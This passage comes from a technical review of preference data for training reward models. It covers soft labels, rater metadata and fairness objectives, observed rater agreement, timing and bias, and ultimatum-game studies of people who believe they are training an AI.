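Accuracy was a poor guide to policy quality. The balanced method predicted held-out preferences almost nine points better than ordinary DPO. The random method was no more accurate than ordinary DPO, but it produced a better policy than the balanced method. Chittepu and colleagues found that the balanced method classified more of the weak preferences correctly and fewer of the strong ones. Accuracy counts both kinds equally, but mistakes on strong preferences harm the policy more. Weights gave slightly higher accuracy than margins but improved the policy much less, so NVIDIA's finding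 that weights work better for reward models may not apply to policies.

A more realistic test used GPT-4.1-mini to compare 5,000 preferences directly. The random method won 62.2% of comparisons with ordinary DPO, while the method using margins from the scores won 56.9%. However, the random method's accuracy was only 0.1 points higher than ordinary DPO's. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a different automatic judge, the random method's lead over the score-based method was less than one point and within the margin of error.

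The results also depend on the judge. UltraRM learned from the same dataset that supplied the training labels, so it may favour models that learned the same preferences. It agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of 512 prompts. Chittepu and colleagues expect people to find comparisons of preferences easier and more consistent than rating scales, and cite a method from decision analysis that relies on similar questions. Raters would still need more time to read four responses instead of two, and an experiment with people would have to show that their answers justify the extra time.

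### Soft labels from models

Developers with only one judgement per pair cannot compute the share of raters who agree, but they can use a model to produce soft labels. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, tested how much it matters that each soft label is matched to its own pair. They trained a model to predict the probability of each preference and combined its predictions with the original choices to make soft labels. They then trained reward models on about 100,000 pairs in three ways: with each soft label on its own pair, with the labels shuffled among pairs in the same group, and with each label replaced by its group's average.

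All three versions had accuracy within one percentage point of a reward model trained on the original choices, and shuffling the labels did not lower accuracy. The reward gaps did differ in size. With the ordinary Bradley–Terry form of the loss, the average gap was 90% as large as with the original choices when each label stayed on its own pair, 82% when the labels were shuffled and 83% when they were averaged. Keeping each label on its own pair also gave larger gaps than shuffling under four other training objectives.

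Averaging the labels shrinks the reward gaps partly because of the shape of the loss. The loss is lowest at a gap of 2.20 for a soft label of 0.9 and at 0.41 for a label of 0.6, an average of 1.30. If both labels are 0.75, the best gap is 1.10 for each. Shuffling leaves the average of these ideal gaps unchanged, so its effect must come from attaching the labels to the wrong responses. As with the random rankings on MultiPref, accuracy on similar data is a poor guide to whether the strength information is real. To find out, a developer has to examine the gaps themselves or the policy they produce.

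The quality of soft labels from a model depends on how well the model estimates what people would choose. A language model that judges responses in place of a person is called an autorater, and a developer can calibrate one to a group of raters by training it to output the share of them who would choose response A. One judgement of each pair can be enough for this training. If the autorater outputs a probability $p$, and $z$ is 1 when a rater chose A and 0 when they chose B, the penalty $(p-z)^2$ is lowest on average when $p$ equals the true share. On pairs like the sky example, where 77% of raters choose A, an output of 0.77 has an average penalty of 0.18 and an output of 1 has an average penalty of 0.23. Training an autorater only to name the winner would not reward an output of 0.77 over an output of 1.

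A calibrated autorater can still be uninformative. If raters choose A on 60% of all pairs, an autorater that outputs 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish close decisions from easy ones. An autorater's estimates also apply only to the kind of people whose choices it was trained on. Its information about a new pair comes from similar pairs that people have already judged, so it may miss a disagreement on a subject its raters never saw.

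## Training experiments with rater metadata and fairness objectives

A reward model's scores reflect the people who supplied its training data. A developer who records who made each choice can account for differences between raters. But adding a fixed number to the reward for each rater or demographic group has no effect on predicted choices, because the number cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Metadata can improve these predictions only by changing the difference between the two rewards or the estimate of how reliably the rater chooses.

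### Five ways to include the rater

In the table, $d$ is again the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses.

| Method | What changes | What training needs | What deployment needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale per rater | The gap becomes $\kappa_j d$ | A rater ID and many choices from each rater | Nothing, because the developer drops $\kappa_j$ |
| Embedding per rater | The reward becomes $r(x,y,e_j)$ | A rater ID and several choices from each rater | The user's embedding, or a generic one |
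| Model or head per group | The reward becomes $r_g(x,y)$ | A group label for every choice | The user's group, or a weight for each group |
| Mixture over unobserved groups | The choice probability becomes $\sum_k \pi_k\,\sigma(d_k)$ | Several choices from each rater, linked by an ID | Some of the user's own choices, or the group shares $\pi_k$ |
| Reliability weight | The loss becomes $-w_j\ln\sigma(d)$ | Repeated pairs or expert checks for each rater | Nothing |

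An embedding $e_j$ is a list of numbers that training adjusts to represent rater $j$'s tastes. A head is a small final layer, so each group can have its own on a shared network.

The last column matters because no rater is present when the finished model runs. A scale or a weight only corrects the training data, so the developer can discard it after training. The other three methods produce a reward that differs between people, so someone has to decide whose reward applies to a user who never rated anything.

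In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a generic embedding for unknown users. Part of their training loss uses each rater's own embedding and the rest uses the generic one, so the generic embedding learns what raters have in common. Each personal embedding is a weighted mix of a shared set of components, so the model can fit a rater who has made few choices by learning only a few weights.

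A mixture model infers groups of raters from patterns in their choices. Suppose half the raters prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, and each rater follows their group's preference 85% of the time. If a rater picks a short answer once, the chance that they belong to the first group is 85%. If they do so three times in a row, it is 99.5%. If every rater made only one choice, the developer could not tell which choices came from the same group.

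### Rater identity against demographic group

Demographic metadata would be especially useful if it predicted the judgements of people who had not yet rated anything. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics*, using five datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 raters in the United States. The raters judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, using the kind of prediction head that reward models use. The model received either the text alone or the text with the rater's ID, the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), or both.

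When the test used new texts but raters from the training data, adding demographics improved predictions on all five tasks. Adding the rater's ID improved them much more, and using both made no substantial difference over the ID alone. When the test used new raters, no version did appreciably better than the text alone. If the model had learned how groups differ, demographics should have helped with these new raters, even though an ID could not.

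Orlikowski and colleagues traced the earlier gain to raters whose combination of attributes was unique. In the intimacy data, 16 raters were White women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree, but only one was an Asian woman aged 35 to 39 with a graduate degree, so her profile works as a rater ID. The model improved most for raters with unique profiles and showed no consistent gain for those with common ones.

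Orlikowski and colleagues cite a conflicting result from a 2023 study by Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, in which adding raters' demographics to the text improved predictions but adding their IDs made predictions worse. All of these experiments concern ratings of single texts. Their results may not carry over to comparisons, because a group that rates everything one point higher would make the same choices between responses as everyone else.

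### Reward models on PRISM

PRISM is a dataset of conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries, who gave 68,371 ratings and filled in a detailed survey. According to *PEARL* (2026), it is the only public preference dataset with lasting user IDs, user features, numerical ratings and several responses to each prompt. The much larger Chatbot Arena dataset contains anonymous votes.

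Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, trained a reward model on pooled PRISM preferences, and it predicted 64.0% of the choices of raters it had not seen. Raj then estimated a slope $\alpha_j$ and an offset $\beta_j$ for each of 1,394 raters, so that the predicted rating was $\alpha_j r + \beta_j$. Because a rater with few ratings gives a noisy estimate, the method pulls each one towards the population average. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

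$$\omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+V_j},$$

where $\tau^2$ is the true variance between raters and $V_j$ is the error variance of this rater's estimate. If $\tau^2$ is 100 and $V_j$ is 50, a rater who appears to score 12 points above average gets an offset of 8 points.

On PRISM's 100-point scale, the typical error in predicting ratings was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with separate estimates, and 23.3 after the adjustment, which is 8.6% lower than with the shared slope and offset. The share of choices predicted correctly did not change, because a positive slope and an offset never reverse the order of two responses. The logistic loss on choices improved by 5.7% on average but barely improved for the typical pair.

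Raj also checked whether demographics could replace the individual estimates. Of six attributes, including age, education and political orientation, only gender had a significant effect after correction for multiple tests. It explained 1.8% of the variation in raters' offsets. Since offsets cancel in a comparison, even this effect would not change predicted choices.

Fitting a separate reward model to each person can leave too little data for each model. *EXACT* (2026) tested personal reward models on ten PRISM raters with about 20 pairs each, and the models predicted between 49.6% and 58.9% of choices, depending on the base model. *Drift* (2025) notes that no PRISM user contributed more than 50 instances, too few to build a reliable reward model for one person. General reward models also have trouble predicting individual preferences. On *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests this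 ability, the best general model scored below 76% in every domain.

Two years after PRISM, Kirk and colleagues tested personalisation with 530 of its participants, who talked with four language models without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained two of the models on PRISM preferences with DPO.

| Model | Chosen after first response | Average rating compared with the untuned model |
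|---|---|---|
| Tuned with an embedding per person | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | |
| Prompted with facts about the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the benefit came from training on a varied group of people. Information about the individual added about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The prompts contained either demographics alone or demographics with a summary of the person's stated preferences and past conversations. The prompted models did worse than the untuned model, largely because they gave shorter answers.

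Some results reported for PRISM use simulated preferences instead of human choices. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), GPT-4o simulated users with PRISM participants' attributes and generated about 110,000 preferences. These may differ from the participants' own preferences. Kirk and colleagues found that when GPT-4o read a participant's four conversations and profile, it picked that participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time.

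### Three meanings of fairness

Researchers use "fairness" to mean a property of a response, equal treatment of groups of raters, or the absence of systematic bias in the scores. A reward model can have any one of these without the others, and each needs its own objective.

A response may be unfair to someone, for instance by denigrating a protected class, which InstructGPT's labelers could flag. Let $z$ be 1 if a rater flags the response and 0 otherwise, and let $f(x,y)$ be the model's estimate of the chance of a flag. Training minimises

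$$-z\ln f(x,y)-(1-z)\ln\big(1-f(x,y)\big),$$

and the developer can then train the language model on $r(x,y)-\lambda f(x,y)$. The flags do not determine $\lambda$, which sets how much helpfulness the developer will give up to avoid an unfair response. They also reflect the views of whoever did the flagging, so the fairness score may itself be less accurate for some groups of raters.

Equal accuracy across groups concerns how well the model predicts each group's choices, whatever those choices are about. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on choices by group $g$, and $p_g$ is the group's share of the data, ordinary training and worst-group training solve

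$$\min_\theta \sum_g p_g L_g(\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta).$$

Suppose 70% of raters always choose response A and 30% always choose response B. Ordinary training gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's, with a loss of 0.36 for the majority and 1.20 for the minority. Worst-group training gives A and B equal rewards, so both groups have a loss of 0.69, but the model no longer ranks either response above the other. A worst-group objective is more useful when the groups' preferences are compatible and the model fits one group poorly.

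Careless raters create a further problem for worst-group training. If one group chooses A over B 95% of the time and another flips coins, the coin-flippers' loss can never fall below 0.69, and any gap between the rewards for A and B raises it. Worst-group training would therefore keep the rewards equal and learn nothing from the careful group. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss from its actual loss avoids this, but the developer has to estimate that minimum, which is hard for a small group.

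The third meaning concerns scores that depend on something irrelevant, such as length. One objective adds a penalty for the correlation between reward and length $\ell$ to the ordinary loss $L$:

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathrm{corr}\big(r_\theta(x,y),\ell(y)\big)^2.$$

Reducing a reward model's reliance on length, tone and flattery needs no information about raters. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) reports that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's scores correlated strongly with length and noticeably with tone and flattery, while all three correlations were close to zero for the paper's corrected model.

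Removing a correlation can also remove a real preference. In PRISM-X, every extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied the odds of choosing it by 1.57, and some of the extra text was presumably useful. *Preference learning in shades of gray* takes nearly the opposite approach, giving the reward model length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt as extra inputs. On a measure of how well the model separates chosen from rejected responses, where 0.5 is chance, this raised the score from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. But a model that predicts raters' choices better because it is given the length may have learned their bias towards long answers more accurately.

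### Reward as a resource to share out

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, try to correct many biases at once without naming them. They treat reward as a resource and each comparison as a recipient whose allocation $a_i$ is its reward gap. For $n$ comparisons, they measure equality with

$$F(a)=\frac{\big(\sum_i a_i\big)^2}{\sum_i a_i^2},$$

which for positive gaps ranges from 1, when one comparison has all the reward, to $n$, when every gap is the same. Dividing by $n$ gives Jain's index, a standard measure of fairness in computer networks. One version of their objective adds this measure to the ordinary loss:

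$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ln\sigma(a_i)-\alpha F(a).$$

Another version multiplies the loss by $F(a)^\gamma$. The loss is positive and training minimises it, so this version favours equal gaps only if $\gamma$ is negative.

The objective works against the methods that use preference strength. Two comparisons with gaps of 1 and 3 have an $F$ of 1.6, and $F$ reaches its maximum of 2 when the gaps are equal. If one rater slightly preferred a response and another strongly preferred theirs, the difference between 1 and 3 would be correct, but the fairness term would shrink it.

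The measure also does not directly target the problem that motivated it. Ouyang and colleagues found that an ordinary reward model gave much higher scores on helpfulness data than on harmlessness data. Adding a positive constant to every helpfulness score would widen that difference without changing any gap, so $F$ would stay the same. The two sets of scores moved closer together in their experiments, but the objective does not guarantee this.

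The two fair versions were about as accurate as the ordinary reward model on the Anthropic dataset that supplied the training data, at 73.6% and 74.0% compared with 73.8%. They also showed a smaller difference in score between more and less stereotypical sentences. Used with DPO on a Llama 3 model, the method raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 16.7% to 20.5% with the added term and 21.1% with the multiplied one. An existing method that penalises length directly reached 20.9%, so the general approach did about as well on this test.

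Ouyang and colleagues state that their notion of fairness differs from social bias. It also differs from equal treatment of raters, because the objective doesn't include who made each choice. A model could give every comparison the same gap while reversing the preferences of a minority.

### An experiment on preference averaging

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters in three groups of 20, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers, and collected 971 comparisons on 20 prompts. They compared one reward model for everyone with a method that sorts choices into three clusters, without using the true group labels, and trains a separate model on each. A quarter of the raters were in the test set.

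| Accuracy | One reward model | One model per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 46.9% | 67.9% |
| Group 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Group 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Group 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| Gap between best and worst | 15.9 points | 9.6 points |

Overall accuracy rose by 21 points, but it started below chance. The result shows that a single model can fail completely when raters' tastes conflict, but it does not show that separate models would add 21 points to a reward model that already works. Group 1, which the single model served best, became the worst served. The paper calls this group the majority, but all three groups had the same number of raters, so the experiment does not test how being small affects a group.

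The narrower gap is weaker evidence. If the 15 test raters came evenly from the three groups, each group supplied about 81 test comparisons. With samples of that size, the gap between the best and worst groups would average about nine points even if true accuracy were 68% for all three. The remaining 9.6-point gap could therefore be due to chance, and the drop from 15.9 points is too small to establish that the method treats groups more equally.

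The design also favors the method, because the groups differed mainly in how long they liked answers to be, and the clustering used the length of the responses each rater had preferred. Gopinadh and colleagues describe the setting as noise-free, although their simulated raters were only 80% to 85% consistent with their group. A controlled experiment like this can show that averaging can cause harm, but not how often real raters fall into distinct groups or whether clustering would find those groups among tired or careless people. The experiment also did not train a language model, so it cannot show whether one would improve. PRISM-X, which studied real people, found only a small benefit from adding individual tastes to pooled training.

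### The case against demographic metadata

A model given a demographic label may respond to a stereotype of the group. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) asked 23 language models to rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without an instruction to answer as a member of a demographic group. They compared the answers with 43,402 human ratings from the collection that Orlikowski and colleagues assembled.

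In models tuned to follow instructions, the label made scores match Black raters' scores less closely on average, especially on offensiveness. Black raters scored texts 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did on a scale from 0 to 1, but the label raised the models' scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost the same as the average, yet the label "woman" raised the models' scores by 0.039. Before instruction tuning, the same label moved the models' scores closer to those of every group.

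One reply is that these models received a label but were not trained on the group's choices, and that such training might have corrected the stereotype. When Orlikowski and colleagues trained a model this way, it no longer did worse than with the text alone, but demographics still barely improved its predictions for new raters. A stronger reply is that leaving out the label does not make a model neutral. Without a label, most of the instruction-tuned models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested matched White raters more closely than Black or Asian raters. The developer needs demographic data to discover this difference, even if the reward model never receives that data.

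Small groups make training and checking difficult. Two genders, eight age bands, three races and three levels of education give 144 combinations, but the intimacy data have only 237 raters, an average of fewer than two per combination. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore used at most two attributes at a time. Pulling noisy estimates towards the average, as Raj does for individuals, reduces error but also shrinks real differences. In the earlier example, if the error variance were 300 instead of 50, a true difference of 12 points would shrink to 3. Recruiting more people from the group costs more but avoids this shrinkage.

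Metadata can also identify people. PRISM's profiles include age, religion, ethnicity, education, employment and marital status, and Orlikowski and colleagues' results show that a few such facts can easily single someone out. In the PRISM-X survey, participants rated the acceptability of methods that learn from their explicit judgements or stated preferences at 74 out of 100, compared with 53 for methods that infer preferences from data such as demographics or chat history. A random rater ID reveals less than a profile and usually predicts better, although an embedding learned from a person's choices may still reveal something about them.

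A worst-group objective uses group labels only to calculate the loss. The reward model receives only the prompt and response, so it cannot stereotype people based on a group label, and users do not have to disclose which groups they belong to. Raters still have to disclose theirs, and the objective protects only the groups that the developer recorded.

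## Observed behaviour of raters and their signals

If a developer gives extra weight to labels that raters agree on, feel strongly about or give quickly, they are assuming that agreement, strength of feeling and speed reflect preferences. Researchers can test part of that assumption without training a reward model, by observing several people judge the same pair or one person judge it twice.

### Agreement with others and with oneself

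Researchers usually report agreement between raters as a coefficient called kappa or alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (De Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), three people judged each of 1,000 pairs from an Anthropic dataset, and their alpha was 0.25. Their judgments matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time.

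Ties account for some of the low agreement between raters. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, only one of them saw a tie.

Raters also contradict their own earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries and judged 75 of the pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. Someone who picked their favourite 80% of the time would be equally consistent, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The inconsistency did not come from guessing what a stranger wanted, since the queries were the raters' own.

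Raters agree with themselves more than with each other. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, asked 14 students to compare translations and repeated some pairs. Agreement (alpha) averaged 0.51 within a rater and 0.24 between raters. Among the five most self-consistent students, agreement between raters rose to 0.39, so inconsistency within raters explained only part of the disagreement between them.

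Inconsistency may also shift the average label in one direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that one PRISM participant rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

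### What raters report about their choices

Stated confidence is calibrated if people who say they are 80% sure are right 80% of the time. A preference has no correct answer to check against, so the closest tests are whether the rater later makes the same choice and whether other people agree.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated 74% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 59% of those they had marked "slightly better". The difference could be due to chance because the two groups contained only 46 and 29 pairs, although the larger HelpSteer3 dataset also showed more agreement on stronger preferences. Both results concern preference strength, which differs from confidence because a rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better. Neither shows whether a rater who reports 90% confidence is calibrated.

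Raters also use scales differently. In a study of aesthetic judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of scores at either end of a five-point scale ranged from 10% for one rater to 81% for another. An extreme score from the second rater is weak evidence that they felt strongly. Kreutzer and colleagues reduced this problem by standardising each rater's scores, which raised agreement between raters (alpha) from 0.23 to 0.28.

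In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three raters to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each response. A developer could check this estimate by asking ten people, unlike a rater's report of how strongly they prefer a response. Padmakumar and colleagues used the average of the three estimates as their measure of public preference, without checking it this way.

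Raters' written reasons may be less informative than they look. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between responses and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants did not notice 91% of these swaps, and their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as much time. This does not show that the original choices were arbitrary, and some explanations fitted the original response better than the swapped one. But a fluent explanation is weak evidence that the dataset records the choice the rater meant to make.

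### What response time measures

Raters who compare texts spend much of their response time reading. De Langis and colleagues measured reading time per word by blurring the text and having participants uncover it with the mouse. Raters who disagreed with each other took 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for raters who agreed.

The direction of the difference fits the drift-diffusion model, but the difference is small, at about six seconds for two responses of average length (272 words together). The total length of the texts had a standard deviation of 225 words, which corresponds to about 70 seconds at the same pace, so a developer who used the raw time would mostly be measuring length.

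Recorded reading time can also be longer for opposite reasons. Raters who agreed with each other were more likely to have reread something, which looks like checking, while raters who disagreed were more likely to have moved back and forth between the two responses, which looks like hesitation.

Forms with several questions also add time unrelated to the choice. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people read two stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six qualities. The median time per pair, including reading, deciding and filling in the ratings, was 108 seconds for the fastest rater and 418 for the slowest. MultiPref's times have the same problem. Asking for the overall choice first and recording its time separately would exclude the time spent on the other ratings, but not the time spent reading.

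Very fast and very slow answers can both be signs of carelessness. *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024) reports that when two raters' scores differed widely, one rater had often either scored several responses identically in a very short time or taken more than 1,000 seconds. ResponseRank would treat the careless fast answers as strong preferences.

Practice shortens response times too. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three students labelling the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds in a late batch. If a developer ranked all of one rater's answers by speed, later answers would tend to look stronger simply because the rater had practised. Comparing answers only within a batch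 would reduce this error.

### Why raters disagree

Zhang and colleagues found that raters had diverging preferences on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. They read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages for the categories add up to more than 100.

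| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
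| Refusals | Two ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Errors are a minority in both datasets, which counts against treating all disagreement as noise. The percentages are rough, however. When three of the researchers independently classified 50 further pairs from each dataset, their agreement reached a kappa of only about 0.59. The researchers also inferred causes from the texts without asking the raters, so a difference in length between two responses, for example, may not have decided anyone's vote.

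The cause matters because a vote hides it. If three of four raters choose response A, the soft label is 0.75 whatever their reasons, yet the developer should respond differently in each case:

- **Underspecified prompts.** One prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database. One response describes the server and the other starts acting as one. More votes would not reveal what the user meant, so the developer needs the missing context, or should reward a response that asks for it.
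- **Style and taste.** Users will differ in the same way as raters, so the developer should keep the individual votes and, if possible, learn whose taste each one reflects.
- **Refusals.** Whether the model should answer a risky question is a policy decision. Some developers may want it to refuse if any user thinks it should, which a majority vote would overrule.
- **Errors.** The dissenting rater may be the only one who noticed a false claim. The developer should have someone check the facts, because a label of 0.75 would reward the wrong answer.

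Raters may also disagree about what the instructions mean. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* notes that "helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. The remedy is to define the word, even though their disagreement looks like a difference in taste. *Beyond Consensus* similarly distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

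An even split can also come from indifference. Padmakumar and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for the best season. If the responses are "fall" and "autumn", people may split evenly because the answers mean the same thing. If they are "fall" and "summer", people may split just as evenly while holding firm and opposite views. Agreement can be the same in both cases, but a good measure of preference strength could distinguish them.

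### Changes within one person

A rater's judgement may also change with their mood, attention or working conditions. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. Suppose a fraction $f$ of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises their chance of choosing the validating response from $p_0$ to $p_0 + \delta$. The chance across all labels is then

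$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If 20% of labels come from strained raters and the shift is 15 percentage points, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47 and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not remove the shift. Policy training can enlarge it, because the best policy multiplies the odds of the validating response by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. If $\lambda$, the weight of the drift penalty, is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

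Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it appears. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the shift harder to estimate but does not change its average size.

The algebra follows from the paper's assumptions, but the values are illustrative, and the study did not measure the state of any preference rater. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. The most direct prediction is that raters will prefer validating responses more strongly as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records that developers keep private.

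The paper also proposes an audit that outsiders could run, comparing three versions of one open model on 200 prompts to check whether validating language is concentrated in replies about distress. A positive result would not show that raters caused the pattern, since the training data and the developer's aims could also produce it.

Abdulmumin and colleagues did measure changes over time, though in students' sentiment labels for tweets. Agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Runs of identical labels grew longer, which may mean that the students were paying less attention. Agreement fell most sharply after the students' labelling speed had levelled off, so response times would not have revealed the drop.

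Timing was the strongest predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for tweets they labelled more than a day apart. But the students also worked at similar times in the early batches, so the effects of fatigue and timing are hard to separate. The decline also differs from the bias that the audit framework describes. Falling agreement shows that the raters' labels diverged, whereas strain that affected all raters in the same way could leave agreement high.

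### When everyone makes the same mistake

When raters share an error, their agreement can be mistaken for confidence. Suppose a false answer sounds authoritative enough that each rater has an 80% chance of choosing it over the correct one. Four independent raters will all choose the false answer 41% of the time and all choose the correct one 0.16% of the time, so nearly every unanimous vote on such pairs is wrong. A method that ranks comparisons by agreement would treat these votes as the strongest preferences in the dataset, and adding raters would make a majority for the false answer more likely.

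Real raters share habits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Lambert, lists several, including being swayed by a response's opening, length, formatting and flattery of the user. De Langis and colleagues found that raters skipped more words towards the end of a response, particularly in the response they rejected. All of them could therefore miss a serious error in a final paragraph, or a correction that would have changed their choice.

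Automatic judges can also agree more with each other than with people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two language models gave the same verdict in 82% of comparisons, but each matched human verdicts only about 64% of the time. Some of this gap comes from differences in how often people and models declare ties. Even so, agreement between two models is poor evidence that either one's verdicts reflect what people prefer.

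When raters share an error, a developer cannot find it by testing the reward model on more labels from the same raters, because those labels contain the error too. Experts, or raters who work under different conditions, may expose the error, provided they do not also make it.

### What observation cannot settle

Suppose a rater picks the shorter response in 19 of 20 pairs where most colleagues pick the longer one. The rater may like brevity, may have misunderstood the instructions, or may be saving time by choosing the quicker read. In each case, the rater could choose quickly and confidently, and make the same choices a week later. A developer who measures reliability by agreement with the majority would give this rater a low score even if the choices accurately reflected an unusual taste.

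A rater who judges the same pair of responses differently in two sessions may have been careless, or may have a weak preference that depends on which considerations come to mind. Discarding the inconsistent answers would remove some noise, but also evidence that the rater values the two responses almost equally.

More signals alone do not solve this problem, because the developer never observes the true preference and so cannot check the signals against it. Experimenters can come closer to observing it by paying participants a known amount for each possible choice, so that they know the direction and size of at least one preference in advance.

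## Behavioural experiments on fairness in people who train AI

Economists can measure how much people care about fairness by testing how much money they will give up for it. In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, two people have a sum of money to divide, say \$10. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither receives anything. A responder who cared only about their own money would accept any offer above zero.

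Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, report that people tend to refuse offers below about 30% of the total. Some refusals could be mistakes, and a careless responder would refuse low offers more often than high ones, because mistakenly refusing \$1 costs less than mistakenly refusing \$5. But carelessness cannot make someone who wants the money refuse more than half the time, since a person choosing at random would refuse only half. It also cannot explain why refusals depend on who made the offer. Treiman and colleagues cite experiments in which people refused more offers from partners described as selfish, and more from members of their own group than from outsiders.

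These differences suggest that responders care about more than the split. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder with an alpha above 0.75 refuses \$3 out of \$10 whoever proposes it, whereas a responder who wants to punish selfishness cares who made the offer. A single refusal doesn't show which motive the responder had, because it both removes the inequality and takes away the proposer's money.

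### Training an AI that makes offers

Treiman and colleagues tested whether people refuse more low offers when they believe an AI is learning from them. In the first experiment, 213 people recruited on Prolific each played 24 rounds as the responder. Half the offers came from a partner described as a human participant and half from one described as an AI. Offers ranged from \$1 to \$6 out of \$10, and the researchers counted offers of \$3 or less as unfair.

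The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI, which they would meet in a follow-up session within a few weeks. The researchers did not say what the AI would learn. In every round, these participants saw a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 participants knew about the follow-up session but heard nothing about training and did not see the webcam picture.

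Refusing an offer cost participants very little. The researchers drew one round at random and paid a bonus of 5% of what the participant had earned in it, so refusing \$3 cost 15 cents if that round was drawn and about 0.6 cents on average. If each amount appeared equally often, refusing every unfair offer reduced the expected bonus by about 5 cents.

The second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who learned that they would never meet the AI but that other participants would. The table shows how much more often each training group refused offers than the control group did, measured in standard deviations between people. The values are calculated from the t-tests that Treiman and colleagues report.

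| Experiment | Who would meet the AI | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The participant | 0.36 | No clear difference |
| Second | The participant | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Second | Other participants only | 0.69 | 0.29 |

The effect on unfair offers appeared in both experiments and did not require any personal benefit. The effect on fair offers is less certain because it appeared only in the second experiment. Treiman and colleagues attribute it mainly to offers of \$4, which give the responder slightly less than half.

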